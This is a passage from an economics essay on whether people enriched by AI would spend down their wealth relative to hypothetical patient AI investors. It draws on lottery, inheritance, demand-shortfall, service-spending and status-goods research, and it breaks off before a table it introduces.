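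Trammell and Patel's conclusion about who ends up richest holds regardless of why some people save more. But the reason matters a great deal for predicting how the average person would behave after becoming rich.

### People who didn't build their fortunes

Lottery winners are a better guide than billionaires to how ordinary people respond to sudden wealth, because winning is random. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote (2001) surveyed people who won the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s and were paid in yearly instalments. When they had received about half the money, they had saved about 16% of it. In Norway, Fagereng, Holm and Natvik (2021) found that winners with little money in the bank spent all of a small prize, around $1,500, within the year. Winners with plenty in the bank and prizes between $8,300 and $150,000 spent slightly less than half.

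Studies of inheritances show a similar pattern. Jeppe Druedahl and Alessandro Martinello studied Danes whose parents had died suddenly, so the heirs could not have planned for the money. After ten years, only about a third of the inheritance remained, a decline of roughly 10% a year. That is several times faster than the richest 400 Americans could be consuming their wealth. In Sweden, Arash Nekoei and David Seim found that less wealthy heirs used up most of their inheritances within a decade, while the wealthiest kept theirs largely intact.

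These windfalls were small compared with what an AI boom might bring. Someone can easily spend half of a $50,000 prize on a car and a holiday, but spending half of $50 million in a year is much harder. Most of the winners and heirs also still had jobs, so they could spend the money without reducing their future income. Someone who had lost their wages and lived entirely on investments would have more reason to be careful.

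How the wealth arrives may also matter. Lottery winners get cash and have to decide what to do with it. People whose pension funds grew a hundredfold would be more like the Norwegian households whose assets rose in price, and might save most of the gain by doing nothing. Giving people shares instead of cash could therefore lower their consumption rate, even if they were free to sell the shares.

Great fortunes have usually not lasted, perhaps because heirs spent too much, but perhaps also because their investments weren't diversified enough. Patel thinks heirs tend to manage capital worse than their parents did and often fail to keep up with economic growth. In the same conversation, Trammell describes heirs who squander fortunes and foundations that spend them as "dissipation shocks" that have kept persistent accumulators from taking over the economy. Patel also points out that before index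 funds, it was very hard to own a small piece of everything. A few companies produced most of the gains, and a family that didn't own them could fall far behind without spending much. AI advisers could prevent that kind of loss, but they wouldn't stop heirs from overspending.

### Money given away

Charity is one of the main ways great fortunes eventually leave private hands. The richest 400 households gave away about 0.6% of their wealth a year, roughly what they paid in individual income taxes. The share given at death is much larger. When an unmarried person on the Forbes list died, deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, removed 55% of the estate reported by their executors. But those estates averaged only 39% of Forbes's estimate of the person's wealth, so the gifts came to at most about a fifth of that estimate.

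Money that people give away often goes to a foundation, which invests it and spends it over many years, so a gift doesn't immediately reduce the wealth that people hold. But American law requires most private foundations to pay out around 5% of their assets each year, which is probably more than the donors would have consumed. At that rate, a foundation's wealth halves relative to a patient AI's in about fourteen years.

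Grants for vaccines or schools may do far more good than a few more decades of compound growth, and may also make people more productive, at least while people still work. But the money a foundation spends on services people use up counts here as consumption, even though the donor receives none of those services. People who are satisfied with what they have could therefore still have a high consumption rate if they want to meet other people's needs soon.

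### The limits of today's goods

Trammell's point that the rich can't buy goods nobody has invented may also help explain how much they save. To consume 5.5% of an $8 billion fortune, someone would have to spend $440 million a year, or about $75,000 per waking hour, and there may not be enough on sale today that they would want to buy at that rate.

Rich people who are far from being billionaires spend most of their income. *The Innovation Engel Curve* (Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2026) used 2.1 billion transactions by about 604,000 American households between 2015 and 2019. The top 1% by income had an average income of $546,000 and spent $358,000, or 66% of it. The next 4% spent 59%. If a household with the top 1%'s average spending had $10 million, it would spend 3.6% of its wealth, though salaries would probably cover most of the spending.

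The very wealthy also buy different things from other people. Carvalho and colleagues classify a firm as a luxury firm if more than half of its sales go to the 1% of households that spend the most. Those households do 30% of their spending at such firms, compared with under 1% for everyone else. The economists' model explains this by assuming that rich people have as much as they want of each mass-market good and spend any extra income on exclusive goods and services, which they never tire of. The model assumes that this second kind of spending has no ceiling, but the data show only that people with half a million dollars a year haven't reached one.

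The historical record is another reason not to assume that everyone would save like today's rich. Dynan and colleagues note that the overall American saving rate did not rise during the twentieth century, despite large growth in income per person. If people saved a larger share of their income simply because they had more money, the country's saving rate should have risen to that of rich people in 1900. Instead, ordinary families found new things to spend their higher incomes on. Saving seems to depend partly on how rich someone is compared with other people at the time. If an AI boom made everyone a hundred times richer, most people might still consume about the same fraction of their income as they do now, while a few at the top continued to save most of theirs.

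## Whether unspent income is invested

The loss formula assumes that whatever people don't consume keeps earning the full return. Suppose an owner has 100, earns 10% a year, and consumes 1 a year. If they reinvest the rest, they have about 10,600 after fifty years, which is 10% less than a patient AI that started with the same amount and consumed nothing. If they instead put the unspent 9 in a safe every year, they consume the same amount but end up with 550, which is 95% less than the AI.

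Most people save so that they or their children can consume later, and someone who already has all they want doesn't have that reason to save. They might work less if they still have a job, let a factory they own stand idle because they don't need the income, or give money to people who will spend it. If they leave the money in a bank, the bank may lend it to a company that builds machines, but the company's owners get most of the return. It is also possible that nobody builds anything and the economy shrinks.

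### The island of fish and coconuts

Imas illustrates this with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts, using nets and ladders that belong to 10 owners. The workers spend all their wages on the two foods. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When someone invents nets that need no workers, the fishermen move to the coconut groves, and cheap fish may leave them better off. Then someone invents an automatic coconut harvester. The workers have no other work to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units of food a day, but the owners want only 200 in total, so most of the machines stop.

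Imas's model puts numbers on this. Workers spend 90% of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20%. Averaging the two, weighted by each group's share of income, gives the economy's propensity to consume, m. People also buy a baseline amount, B, whatever their income. Baseline demand rises as prices fall, but only up to a ceiling. Firms produce just what people buy, so output is Y = B + mY, or

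**Y = B / (1 − m).**

At the start, workers receive 60% of income, so the propensity to consume is m = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. With baseline demand of 38, output is 38/0.38 = 100. Advanced AI then cuts the workers' share to 5% and prices by 30%. This lowers m to 0.235, and baseline demand rises only to 40 because people are close to having enough. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

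The result depends heavily on the assumption that people respond only a little to lower prices. Baseline demand would have to double, to 76.5, to keep output at 100. If it reached 80, output would not fall even if workers earned nothing. But if it rises only to 40, output shrinks once the workers' share drops below 57%, which would take far less than full automation. The figure of 40 was chosen for the example, and nobody has measured the actual figure.

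In this version, the money that owners don't spend drops out of the economy. Normally, extra saving would push down interest rates until companies wanted to borrow and invest it all. Imas therefore adds investment, along with a floor on interest rates. Rates can't fall far below zero because people would rather hold cash than lend at a loss.

Before AI, firms in this second version invest 15% of output. Baseline demand is 23, and output is 23/(1 − 0.62 − 0.15) = 100. After AI, if baseline demand and the 15% stay the same, output is 23/(1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37. Keeping output at 100 would take investment of 53.5, more than three times as much as before, and firms with few customers won't invest that much at any interest rate they can get. They don't even replace all their worn-out machines, so the capital stock shrinks too. The owners now receive 95% of all income, but because they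 try to save so much, their income falls from 40 to about 36.

### Does it help if owners like being rich?

Many rich people seem to want wealth for its own sake, or for the power and status it brings, but *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) shows that this isn't enough to keep their savings invested. The owners in its model enjoy holding wealth as well as consuming. AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%, which could make output 10% higher. But if the central bank keeps the real interest rate unchanged, output ends up about 7% lower. Automation gives firms a reason to buy more machines, weak sales give them a reason to buy fewer, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

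An owner can save by spending less, but other people lose sales unless someone uses the money to build something. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the same change in technology causes a boom, led at first by investment, if the central bank adjusts interest rates to keep everyone employed. Later, weak spending by workers lowers the interest rate needed for full employment, possibly below zero, and the slump can return, though Fornaro and Wolf don't predict that this will happen.

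If interest rates are free to fall, heavy saving by owners can support a larger economy. In the model of Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, automation shifts income to owners who save more as they get richer. Their saving lowers the interest rate, which makes it worthwhile to keep more machines. Once the economy has settled down, the return is

**R = ρ / (1 + θW),**

where ρ is the owners' discount rate, W is their wealth and θ is how strongly they want wealth for itself. With a discount rate of 4%, the return is 2% when θW is 1 and 1% when θW is 3.

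This economy can settle at more than one level of capital. It moves from the low level to the high one only if investors overestimate the returns on AI and finance a building boom. If they recognize their mistake after firms have installed enough machines, share prices fall but the machines stay in use. The economy returns to the low level if they recognize it too early.

People's share of wealth could shrink even in the good outcome, where capital settles at a high level. Owners then consume all their income, so their wealth stops growing. If the return were 1%, they would consume only 1% of their wealth a year, but the wealth of an AI that earned the same return and reinvested all of it would grow 1% a year relative to theirs.

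### Why a collapse is unlikely

Imas doesn't expect AI to shrink the economy. When Trammell told him that the conditions for this were very implausible, Imas replied that this was the point of the essay. He told Patel that for the economy to shrink, owners would have to reach an absolute limit on what they want to spend, and their savings would have to go uninvested. It wouldn't be enough for owners to enjoy each extra purchase less than the last.

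Two of Imas's reasons for doubt don't depend on what owners want. The first is that automation will probably be gradual, because people will keep jobs that require physical presence, trust or human judgement, so wages won't vanish all at once. The second is that governments would react to mass unemployment, for instance with more social insurance or a public investment fund that pays dividends to everyone. Another reason is that owners will probably find new things to buy, which assumes only that they want to consume more.

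All of these would prevent a slump by keeping consumption up, which would be good for displaced workers and the economy, but they wouldn't help people keep their share of wealth in a contest with patient AIs. Investment would prevent a slump and also help people keep their share. Patel finds it crazy to imagine that nobody would want to build more data centres in the middle of an AI boom. With returns of 10% or 30%, interest rates would also be far above their floor. But a high return doesn't attract an owner who wants nothing that money can buy. This reason for doubt therefore depends on some owners wanting something beyond consumption, unless their money stays invested by default. Trammell's examples include political or religious influence and exploring the universe.

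Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) also objects that AI companies can't earn billions unless somebody buys their output, so prices must fall until most people can afford a lot of it. This rules out enormous profits without customers, but a slump is still possible if prices adjust slowly, because in the second version of Imas's model profits fall along with sales.

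Falling prices might also tempt people to delay spending, but according to Marginal Revolution, people who expect to have plenty later get more out of an extra purchase now than later. Cheaper goods also let existing savings buy more. After a 30% fall in prices, $10,000 buys 43% more. However, Trammell and Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and falling prices make debts harder to repay.

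The island example also leaves out what the workers could produce for each other. Unless the owners kept them away from the sea and the groves, they could keep fishing and picking by hand and trade among themselves. They would be poor, but total output wouldn't fall to 200.

### When the young can't afford to save

*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Larry Kotlikoff and two co-authors, describes a different route to low investment, in which the people who would normally save have lost the income to do it. Everyone still wants more than they have, and all savings are invested.

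Each person in the model works when young and lives on savings when old. Young people either write code or provide services that only humans can, called "prayers" in the model. Code and machines together produce everything else. When technology makes code last longer, coders are in great demand at first. Wages rise, the young save more, and the economy booms. But old code accumulates and does much of the work that new coders would have done. For example, hardly anyone will pay for a better chess program once one beats every human. Coders go back to providing services, which lowers wages there too.

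Kotlikoff explains in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* that each generation has to resupply the economy with capital from what it saves when young. The old, who own the machines, use up their savings before they die, and the next generation earns less and therefore saves less. In a simulation that Imas reports, with a saving propensity of 0.2, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. The capital stock ends up 65% smaller and wages 25% lower. With a saving propensity of 0.85, the same change in technology makes people permanently better off.

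Related models give similar results. Gasteiger and Prettner (2022), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, find that automation can leave an economy without long-run growth even if adding capital never lowers its return, because investment comes only from wages. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that better robots are more likely to harm later generations when saving is low, but that governments can prevent this by redistributing income between generations.

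The most important assumption here is that the old leave no inheritances. Kotlikoff accepts that inheritances would let the young buy what machines produce, but sees hardly any evidence that people in rich countries care about the next generation in this way. That may be true of many households, but it doesn't fit the largest fortunes well. Rich elderly people own a large part of the capital, and they mostly don't run down their wealth.

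Automation could also reach a point where it no longer needs workers' savings to fund it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, use the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI labour can pay for further automation. This can happen even if the latest round of automation lowers output, because that round also moves income to people who save more of it. An economy whose owners save 80 cents of each extra dollar, as Imas's do, would pass this point easily. In the version of the model with investment, if output stayed at 100 and owners received 95% of it, total saving would be 53.5, hardly any of it from workers, compared with the 15 that firms had been investing. The low spending that causes the slump on the island would therefore solve the problem in *Robots Are Us*, provided that somebody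 invested the savings.

### Reinvestment by default

Savings can stay invested even if their owner has no wish to invest. A company that keeps its profits and builds a new factory is reinvesting for all its shareholders, including those who never think about it. Shareholders who didn't want this would have to sell their shares or press for dividends. But companies don't always invest the profits they keep. Capital Economics, a consultancy, warns that if a small number of technology firms simply saved their excess profits, demand and incomes could fall across the economy.

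Many people also tell a manager to grow their savings. The manager, human or AI, reinvests the dividends until told to stop. Trammell and Patel consider a future in which the best AI advisers make all investment decisions, and owners differ only in how much they save. They also suggest that AI might let people control what happens to their wealth after they die, so an instruction to keep investing could outlast the person who gave it.

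When a manager buys existing shares, the money goes to the seller rather than into new machines, but the purchase may raise share prices. In Caballero's model, firms build more when the stock market values their machines well above the cost of new ones. Money under management therefore tends to end up in new machines, as long as there is something worth building.

Rules can also keep income invested. Imas would like everyone to own a stake in a public investment fund, and would forbid people to sell their stakes to protect them from bad choices and scams. If such a fund earned 10% a year and paid out 3% of its value, it would reinvest the other 7% regardless of what its members wanted. If it paid out everything it earned, as politicians might prefer, it would not grow.

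These defaults could keep people's money invested for a long time, but owners who already consume all they want would have little reason to defend them. If a relative, a charity or the government asked for half of their fortune, they could agree without consuming any less. An AI adviser might even suggest giving the money away for that reason.

A patient AI would have a reason to refuse, since its aims depend on having more resources later. It would also look for the highest long-run return, and would keep doing so even if a company cut its investment or a fund changed its rules. It wouldn't need human customers either. On Imas's island, a patient AI with some money could rent the idle machines and use them to build more machines. Even one such investor makes a collapse from lack of demand less likely. But the AI would own the new machines, and the islanders who had been content with 10 fish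 and 10 coconuts a day would own a shrinking share of the economy as it grew.

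## Spending on services that people want from other people

A $100 meal that robots grew and cooked uses up machine output that could have gone into building more robots, whereas $100 spent on a piano lesson goes to the teacher. Both are consumption for the buyer, but the lesson may leave people as a group with almost as much wealth as before, depending on what the teacher does with the money. If people under abundance spent most of their money on one another, they could have high consumption rates without falling far behind patient AIs in wealth. Economists disagree about whether people would spend it that way.

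### Why human services get more expensive

Suppose an hour of work produces either one shirt or one haircut, so the two cost the same. Better machines then raise an hour's output to 100 shirts, while a haircut still takes an hour. A barber who could earn the price of 100 shirts for an hour in a factory won't cut hair for less, so a haircut now costs as much as 100 shirts. This is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. The name is slightly misleading, since barbers are no worse at their jobs and people can afford more shirts and more haircuts than before.

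Whether people then spend a larger share of their money on haircuts depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If haircuts become 1% more expensive relative to shirts, people buy about σ% fewer haircuts relative to shirts. A hundredfold rise in the relative price therefore multiplies the ratio of haircut spending to shirt spending by 100^(1−σ). The table assumes people initially spend 20% of their budget on haircuts.

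| Elasticity of substitution | Change in the spending ratio | Haircuts' share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 30 times higher | 88% |
| 0.57 | 7 times higher | 64% |
| 1 | none | 20% |
| 1.5 | 10 times lower | 2% |

The share of spending that goes to human services grows if the elasticity is below 1, because people cut back on haircuts proportionally less than the price rises. The share shrinks if the elasticity is above 1, because people shift more of their spending to goods such as shirts.

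Once factories employ nobody, a barber's pay no longer depends on what a factory would offer. It depends on how much people want haircuts and how many barbers there are. Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human services could then dominate spending. In his example, utility is

**U = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),**

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Human services can never provide more than 1 of the 11 available units of utility. But suppose L stays at 1 because the number of people doesn't change. When K is 1, people spend 9% of their budget on human services. When K is 5, they spend 52%, and when K is 10, they spend 99%. Prices follow marginal utility, and once machine-made goods are plentiful, each doubling of their quantity cuts their price by more than half. Total spending on them falls, although people have more of them than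 ever.

### Cheaper goods and richer buyers

Rising productivity makes shirts cheap relative to haircuts, and it also makes people richer. Baumol's cost disease works through relative prices, which is called the price effect. The income effect is what happens if relative prices stay the same but richer people prefer to spend more of their money on haircuts. (Economists also speak of an income effect of high returns on saving, but here the term concerns what people buy.)

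In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) separate the effects of prices and income using employment in farming, manufacturing and services in 39 countries since the Second World War. They estimate how employment responds to each, then calculate how much of the predicted change within countries each would produce by itself. For services relative to manufacturing, price changes alone account for 27% of the variation and rising income alone for 84%. The figures add up to more than 100% because prices and incomes moved together. If all the overlap is attributed to prices, income still accounts for 73%, and for 98% in farming relative to manufacturing. An earlier version of the paper put income's contribution at over 75%, the figure Imas quotes.

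These percentages are the model's predictions, and the model explains the rise of services less well than the decline of farming. The percentages also depend on how the model represents demand. The economist Timo Boppart studied the United States using a model in which people become less responsive to prices as the economy grows, and he found the two effects about equally important.

In the American household data in Comin and colleagues' paper, a household with a 10% larger budget spends about 12% more on services, 8% more on manufactured goods and 4% more on farm products. This shift toward services is about as strong among the richer half of households as among the poorer half, so it doesn't seem to fade quickly as people get richer.

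People have bought services from other people largely because no machine could supply them, so people made rich by AI might not spend most of their money on one another. A taxi passenger, for example, may want the ride and not care about the driver. The first two elasticities in the table, 0.26 and 0.57, are the paper's estimates for American households and for countries. They mean that cheap shirts are a poor replacement for haircuts, but they don't measure whether people would accept a haircut from a robot. Once robots can cut hair, people's willingness to accept one matters much more, and the elasticity between human and robot haircuts could be well above 1.

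### The case for a lasting human sector

Imas thinks many people would refuse to be served by a robot. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts, and he estimates that these categories employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He gives the example of Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas. Machines can easily make coffee, but customers apparently liked being served by people.

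A machine could do most of a job without removing the value of having a person do the rest. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel asks whether people serving one another could be a large part of an automated economy. Imas replies that ballerinas are a misleading example of such work. AI could take over the paperwork and phone calls that fill much of a doctor's day. If patients will still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person, that part of the job belongs to the relational sector.

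Imas and Graelin Mandel tested the value of human involvement by having people bid for physical art prints described as involving different amounts of AI. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-generated one by 21%. These figures are premiums for exclusivity, not the extra amount people would pay for human work over AI work. Imas attributes the difference to AI work feeling reproducible, however few copies exist. He told Patel that producing 500 copies greatly lowered the price of the human-made print and made "no difference" to the AI one. This doesn't quite match a premium of 21%, though the human premium is larger in both accounts. Part of the human premium may come from the pleasure of owning what others can't have, which is closer to status than to human contact.

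*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports separate experiments that test the effect of labels more directly. According to Columbia Business School's summary, people valued art less if a label attributed it to AI, with joint work by humans and AI falling in between. But they didn't value the same unlabelled piece any more highly when nothing reminded them of AI. The extra value of human work seems to come from the comparison with AI. It could therefore be fragile, or it could grow as AI-made pictures become so common that buyers always have the comparison in mind.

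We can learn less from the experiments about how people would divide a whole budget. Someone might pay double for a human-made print and still buy only one every ten years. People also get much of the human contact they value most for free, from friends and family, and would have more time for it if they didn't have jobs. Imas acknowledges that economists lack the data they need. He would like researchers to offer people the same service with and without a human doing one particular task, and measure how much more people would pay for the version with the human.

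### Why people might spend little on one another

Trammell, who expects newly invented machine-made goods to keep the human share small, also argues that human services will have to compete for people's time. In his illustration, someone spends a fraction L of their time on human services and the rest on machine-made experiences of quality N, and their utility is

**U = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L.**

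Time spent entirely on human services yields a utility of 1. Once time with machines yields more, a person is best off spending no time with human providers, even if they work for free. For example, Trammell says people who prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber wouldn't switch even if the Uber were free.

This helps explain why an expensive human service can take up a small share of spending. A theatre ticket often costs more than a cinema ticket, but people spend far more on films in total. The arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in those industries make up less than 0.6%. The formula exaggerates the effect, though, because it treats a person's hundredth hour with a machine as just as enjoyable as the first, when most people who love films also want to do other things.

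Both economists cite work by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. Capital goods have also been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both trends should have raised labour's share of national income, but in Hubmer's data it fell, because technology kept making capital more useful. Trammell expects this to continue. (Imas told Patel that, on one economist's figures, labour's share hasn't fallen at all if statisticians count it the same way throughout.)

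Invention depends on what people buy. Carvalho and colleagues found that purchases by the top 1% of American households by income are 35% less innovation-intensive than those of other households, measured by the sellers' patents and how often later patents cite them. In their model, only labour can produce exclusive goods. When rich people spend their extra income on these goods, inventing new mass-market goods becomes less profitable, so fewer appear. If the same thing happened under abundance, it would slow the process that Trammell relies on, unless AI made invention so cheap that profits hardly mattered.

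Some models of automation predict that labour's share of income will approach zero even if people keep some jobs permanently. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes work that is essential for growth, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality. In the model, machines eventually do all the essential work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. But nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, because buyers would choose the machine instead. As the supply of computing power grows, wages become a shrinking share of income, even though total wages are at least as high as before AI could do everything.

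Restrepo's estimates suggest how small that part could become. At the high end of the range he cites, a human brain performs perhaps 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains would perform about 10^28. All the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54.

The limit on wages assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for their sick child because it wasn't human, and surely very few would. But if football fans want to watch people play, better robots can't replace the players, and the limit doesn't apply to footballers' wages. Ray and Mookherjee's conditions for a long-run decline in labour's share likewise include that automation is technically possible in every sector.

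Even if Restrepo is right about labour's share of all income, most of what people spend could still go to other people. Suppose machines produce 1,000 a year, of which AI owners receive 900 and reinvest it. People receive 100 and spend 50, of which 40 goes to other people for services. Labour receives under 4% of all income but 80% of what people spend. Whether people keep their share of the world's wealth depends on what happens to that 40.

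### Following the money

Suppose people own wealth of 1,000 and earn 10% on it, so their machines produce 100 a year. Owners spend 50 of this, 10 on machine-made goods and 40 on services from other people. Assume that the goods sell at cost and the services take only time. If the people who receive the 40 save it all, people use up only 10 of the machines' output. The other 90 goes into new machines, and total wealth grows to 1,090. The spending on services moves 40 from the buyers to the providers without reducing this total.

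The result is different if the recipients spend what they earn. Say they also spend 10 on goods for every 40 on services. Of the 40 they receive, they spend 8 on machine-made goods and pay 32 to other people, who spend 6.4 on goods and 25.6 on services. If nobody saves any of their income from services, this continues until the whole 50 has gone on machine-made goods. The table shows the result for different saving rates. The last column assumes that people use up the same fraction of their wealth every year, and compares them with a patient AI that earns the same return and consumes nothing.

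| Share of service earnings saved | Total spending by people | Machine-made goods used up | Years for people's relative wealth to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 50 | 14 |
| 10% | 179 | 36 | 19 |
| 50% | 83 | 17 | 42 |
| 100% | 50 | 10 | 69 |

In the top row, people spend 25% of their wealth, but only 5% of their wealth leaves the group. They pay the other 20%, or 200, to each other. Adding up everyone's individual consumption would therefore greatly overstate how fast people as a group draw down their wealth. The rate that matters for the group is the machine output people use up, plus anything else they hand over to AI owners, as a fraction of their wealth.

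This also means that if 50 is everything people spend in a year, including what service workers spend, the amount used up is 10, with no further rounds of spending to count.

Who receives the money makes a large difference to how much of it is spent again. If most of it went to a few star performers, they might save much of it, as today's highest earners do. Nurses and waiters would probably save much less. *Income-driven Labor Market Polarization* (Comin, Danieli and Mestieri, 2020) finds that as Americans grew richer between 1980 and 2016, demand shifted towards both low-skill and high-skill jobs. This shift can account for 90% of the increase in low-skill occupations' share of total wages and 35% of the increase for high-skill ones. If spending under abundance followed that pattern, a good deal of the 40 would go to people who spent most of it again, and the result would be closer to the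 top of the table than the bottom.

Human services also use machine output. A restaurant meal needs food and a building, even if the customer is mainly paying for the chef and the waiter. If a quarter of the 40 pays for machine output like this, people use up 20 in the first round instead of 10. A massage in the client's home would use much less.

But if people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, as they nearly do in Trammell's first example, they might bid up the price of a ballet ticket a thousandfold without using any more machine output. Some person would still own the money after each sale, so people's wealth could grow almost as fast as a patient AI's.

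### Buying from and selling to AI owners

Patel objects that people's trade with one another is "not a closed loop", because people spend some of their money on automated goods, while machines have no reason to pay a human barista. He expects the human economy to become a shrinking share of the whole economy.

How much people lose when money leaves depends on who makes a profit. Suppose people and AIs each start with 1,000 and earn 10%, and service workers save everything they earn. People again pay 10 for machine-made goods.

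| Who sells the goods | People's wealth after a year | AIs' wealth after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Either, at cost | 1,090 | 1,100 |
| Human-owned companies, with a profit of 4 | 1,094 | 1,100 |
| AI-owned companies, with a profit of 4 | 1,090 | 1,104 |
| AI-owned companies, with a profit of 4, while AIs pay people 5 for services | 1,095 | 1,099 |

Buying at cost from an AI-owned company is no worse for people than buying from a human-owned one. If the AI company receives 10, it uses up 10 of output to supply the goods. If it can charge 10 for something that takes only 6 to produce, the extra 4 moves from people to AIs, and the AIs can reinvest it. People who own shares in the companies they buy from keep that profit among themselves.

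The last row requires AIs to want something from people. Imas told Patel he had no reason to expect that an AI making its own decisions would prefer to deal with humans, though it might still hire them. In Restrepo's model, people are worth hiring because they save computing power, but that also limits their pay. Patel doubts that hiring people would be worthwhile even for that reason once production relies on AIs that think thousands of times faster.

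If AI owners would hire people, the services people provide to one another also have a cost. If a masseur could earn 5 from an AI owner but spends the day with human clients, people as a group have 5 less than they could have had. At first, that lost income might be a large part of what the clients pay. If Restrepo is right that pay stops keeping up with growth, it would become trivial compared with everything people owned.

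## Status and goods in fixed supply

Buying a house on the world's finest beach, like buying a piano lesson, transfers money to someone else and uses up almost nothing. If everyone becomes ten times richer, they may bid ten times as much for the house, but the beach stays the same size. By contrast, if everyone becomes ten times richer and competes for the largest yacht by ordering one ten times as large, shipyards use up machine output that could have gone into new machines, and nobody moves up in the ranking. Economists call both the house and the yacht positional goods, although only the yacht necessarily serves what Keynes called a relative need.

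### Two meanings of "positional"

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) without clearly defining it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, interprets positional goods as scarce goods whose supply can't increase much, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Nature limits the supply of some, such as landscapes, and nobody can paint another Old Master. Others, such as status symbols and undiscovered holiday spots, lose their appeal as more people get them.

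Robert Frank, whose usage most economists now follow, instead uses "positional goods" to mean goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with what other people have. Someone who loves a remote beach and doesn't care what anyone else owns wants a positional good in Hirsch's sense but not in Frank's. A large car is positional in Frank's sense but not in Hirsch's, since factories can make as many as people will buy.

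Hirsch thought that no amount of growth could satisfy the desire for distinction and exclusive access. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are in limited supply but finds Hirsch too pessimistic. Not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons, but a rich society can build pleasant homes elsewhere, so fixed supply matters much only if people won't accept a substitute.

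### Bidding for the same beach

People who have nearly enough machine-made goods may put more of their money into bidding for land. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models this with a basic resource that people can either consume directly or turn into machine-made goods. They also pay rent for something in fixed supply, such as land. If everyone has the same relative taste for land and for the basic resource, then

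**total rent = k × (total resource − resource used for machine-made goods),**

where k is how strongly people want land compared with the basic resource. Suppose k is 0.5 and there are 100 units of the resource. If 60 go into machine-made goods, total rent is 20. If better machines cut that to 20 units, rent doubles to 40. But if people respond to lower prices by buying so much more that production takes 80 units, rent falls to 10. When people are identical, rent rises if the curvature of their utility from machine-made goods is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Cheap goods therefore don't always make land expensive.

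Owners of expensive sites consume less than the prices suggest. Someone who pays $10 million for a beach house has swapped one asset for another. If other investments earn 30% a year and the house rises in value by 25%, living there costs the owner the 5% difference, or $500,000 in the first year. Some owners make large profits, as Dan Snyder did with an American football team that he bought for $800 million in 1999 and agreed to sell for $6.05 billion in 2023 (Martin 2024, *A Different Take on Customer Value*). The price rose by about 9% a year while Snyder enjoyed belonging to one of the country's most exclusive groups, the team owners. Martin doubts that the profit made up for having to leave that group.

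### A contest in display

The yacht owners' problem is easiest to see if they have all the goods they want for their own enjoyment. Each has wealth W, spends D on display and keeps the rest invested. Their rank depends on how D compares with average display, A, so

**U = ln(W − D) + s × ln(D/A),**

where s is how much they care about rank. The best choice is D = sW/(1 + s). With s at 0.02, everyone spends about 2% of their wealth on display each year. If they all become a thousand times richer, they spend a thousand times as much, still 2% of their wealth, and the ranking is the same as before.

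If everyone halved their display, they would all keep their rank and have an extra 1% of their wealth to invest. But anyone who did this alone would lose more from the drop in rank than they gained from the extra wealth. Frank's *Are Positional Externalities Different?* compares the harm from this competition to pollution and proposes a remedy modelled on government charges on industrial waste. People may also feel pressure to compete even if they don't want to win. *NFTs as a Data-Rich Test Bed* (2025), a model of status spending on digital tokens, assumes that comparisons with people who display more matter at least as much as those with people who display less.

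The fraction people spend on display stays at 2% only if their utility from the wealth they keep is logarithmic. If that utility has a curvature of 0.5, becoming a hundred times richer cuts the fraction to about a tenth of what it was. If the curvature is above 1, the fraction rises as people get richer.

Expensive purchases can also show off wealth without wasting much. Some limited-edition sneakers sell for nine to eleven times the price of similar pairs, so about nine-tenths of the price pays for exclusivity and goes to whoever sells them. Veblen, who coined the term "conspicuous consumption", thought instead that both idleness and lavish spending bring esteem because they are wasteful.

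### Why caring about status can raise saving

When people compete for status through what they visibly consume, wealth doesn't raise their rank while it stays invested. But they can use it to buy a bigger yacht later, when they will probably still care about rank. Arrow and Dasgupta (2009) make this point in *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure* to dispute the common view that rivalry must lead people to consume too much. They identify a class of utility functions for which, if working hours are fixed, people who care about rank save exactly as much as would be best for them collectively.

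Rivalry can even make people save more than they would if they didn't care about others' consumption. In the model of Harbaugh (1996), in *Falling Behind the Joneses*, utility depends on a person's consumption divided by average consumption raised to the power δ. If δ is 0, people ignore what others consume, and if it is 1, only relative consumption matters. Among identical people who face no risk, this has the same effect on saving as replacing their curvature γ with

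**γ − δ(γ − 1).**

The table uses the earlier formula for a long-lived owner, with a curvature of 2, a 30% return and a 1% discount rate. The last column compares the owner with a patient AI that consumes nothing.

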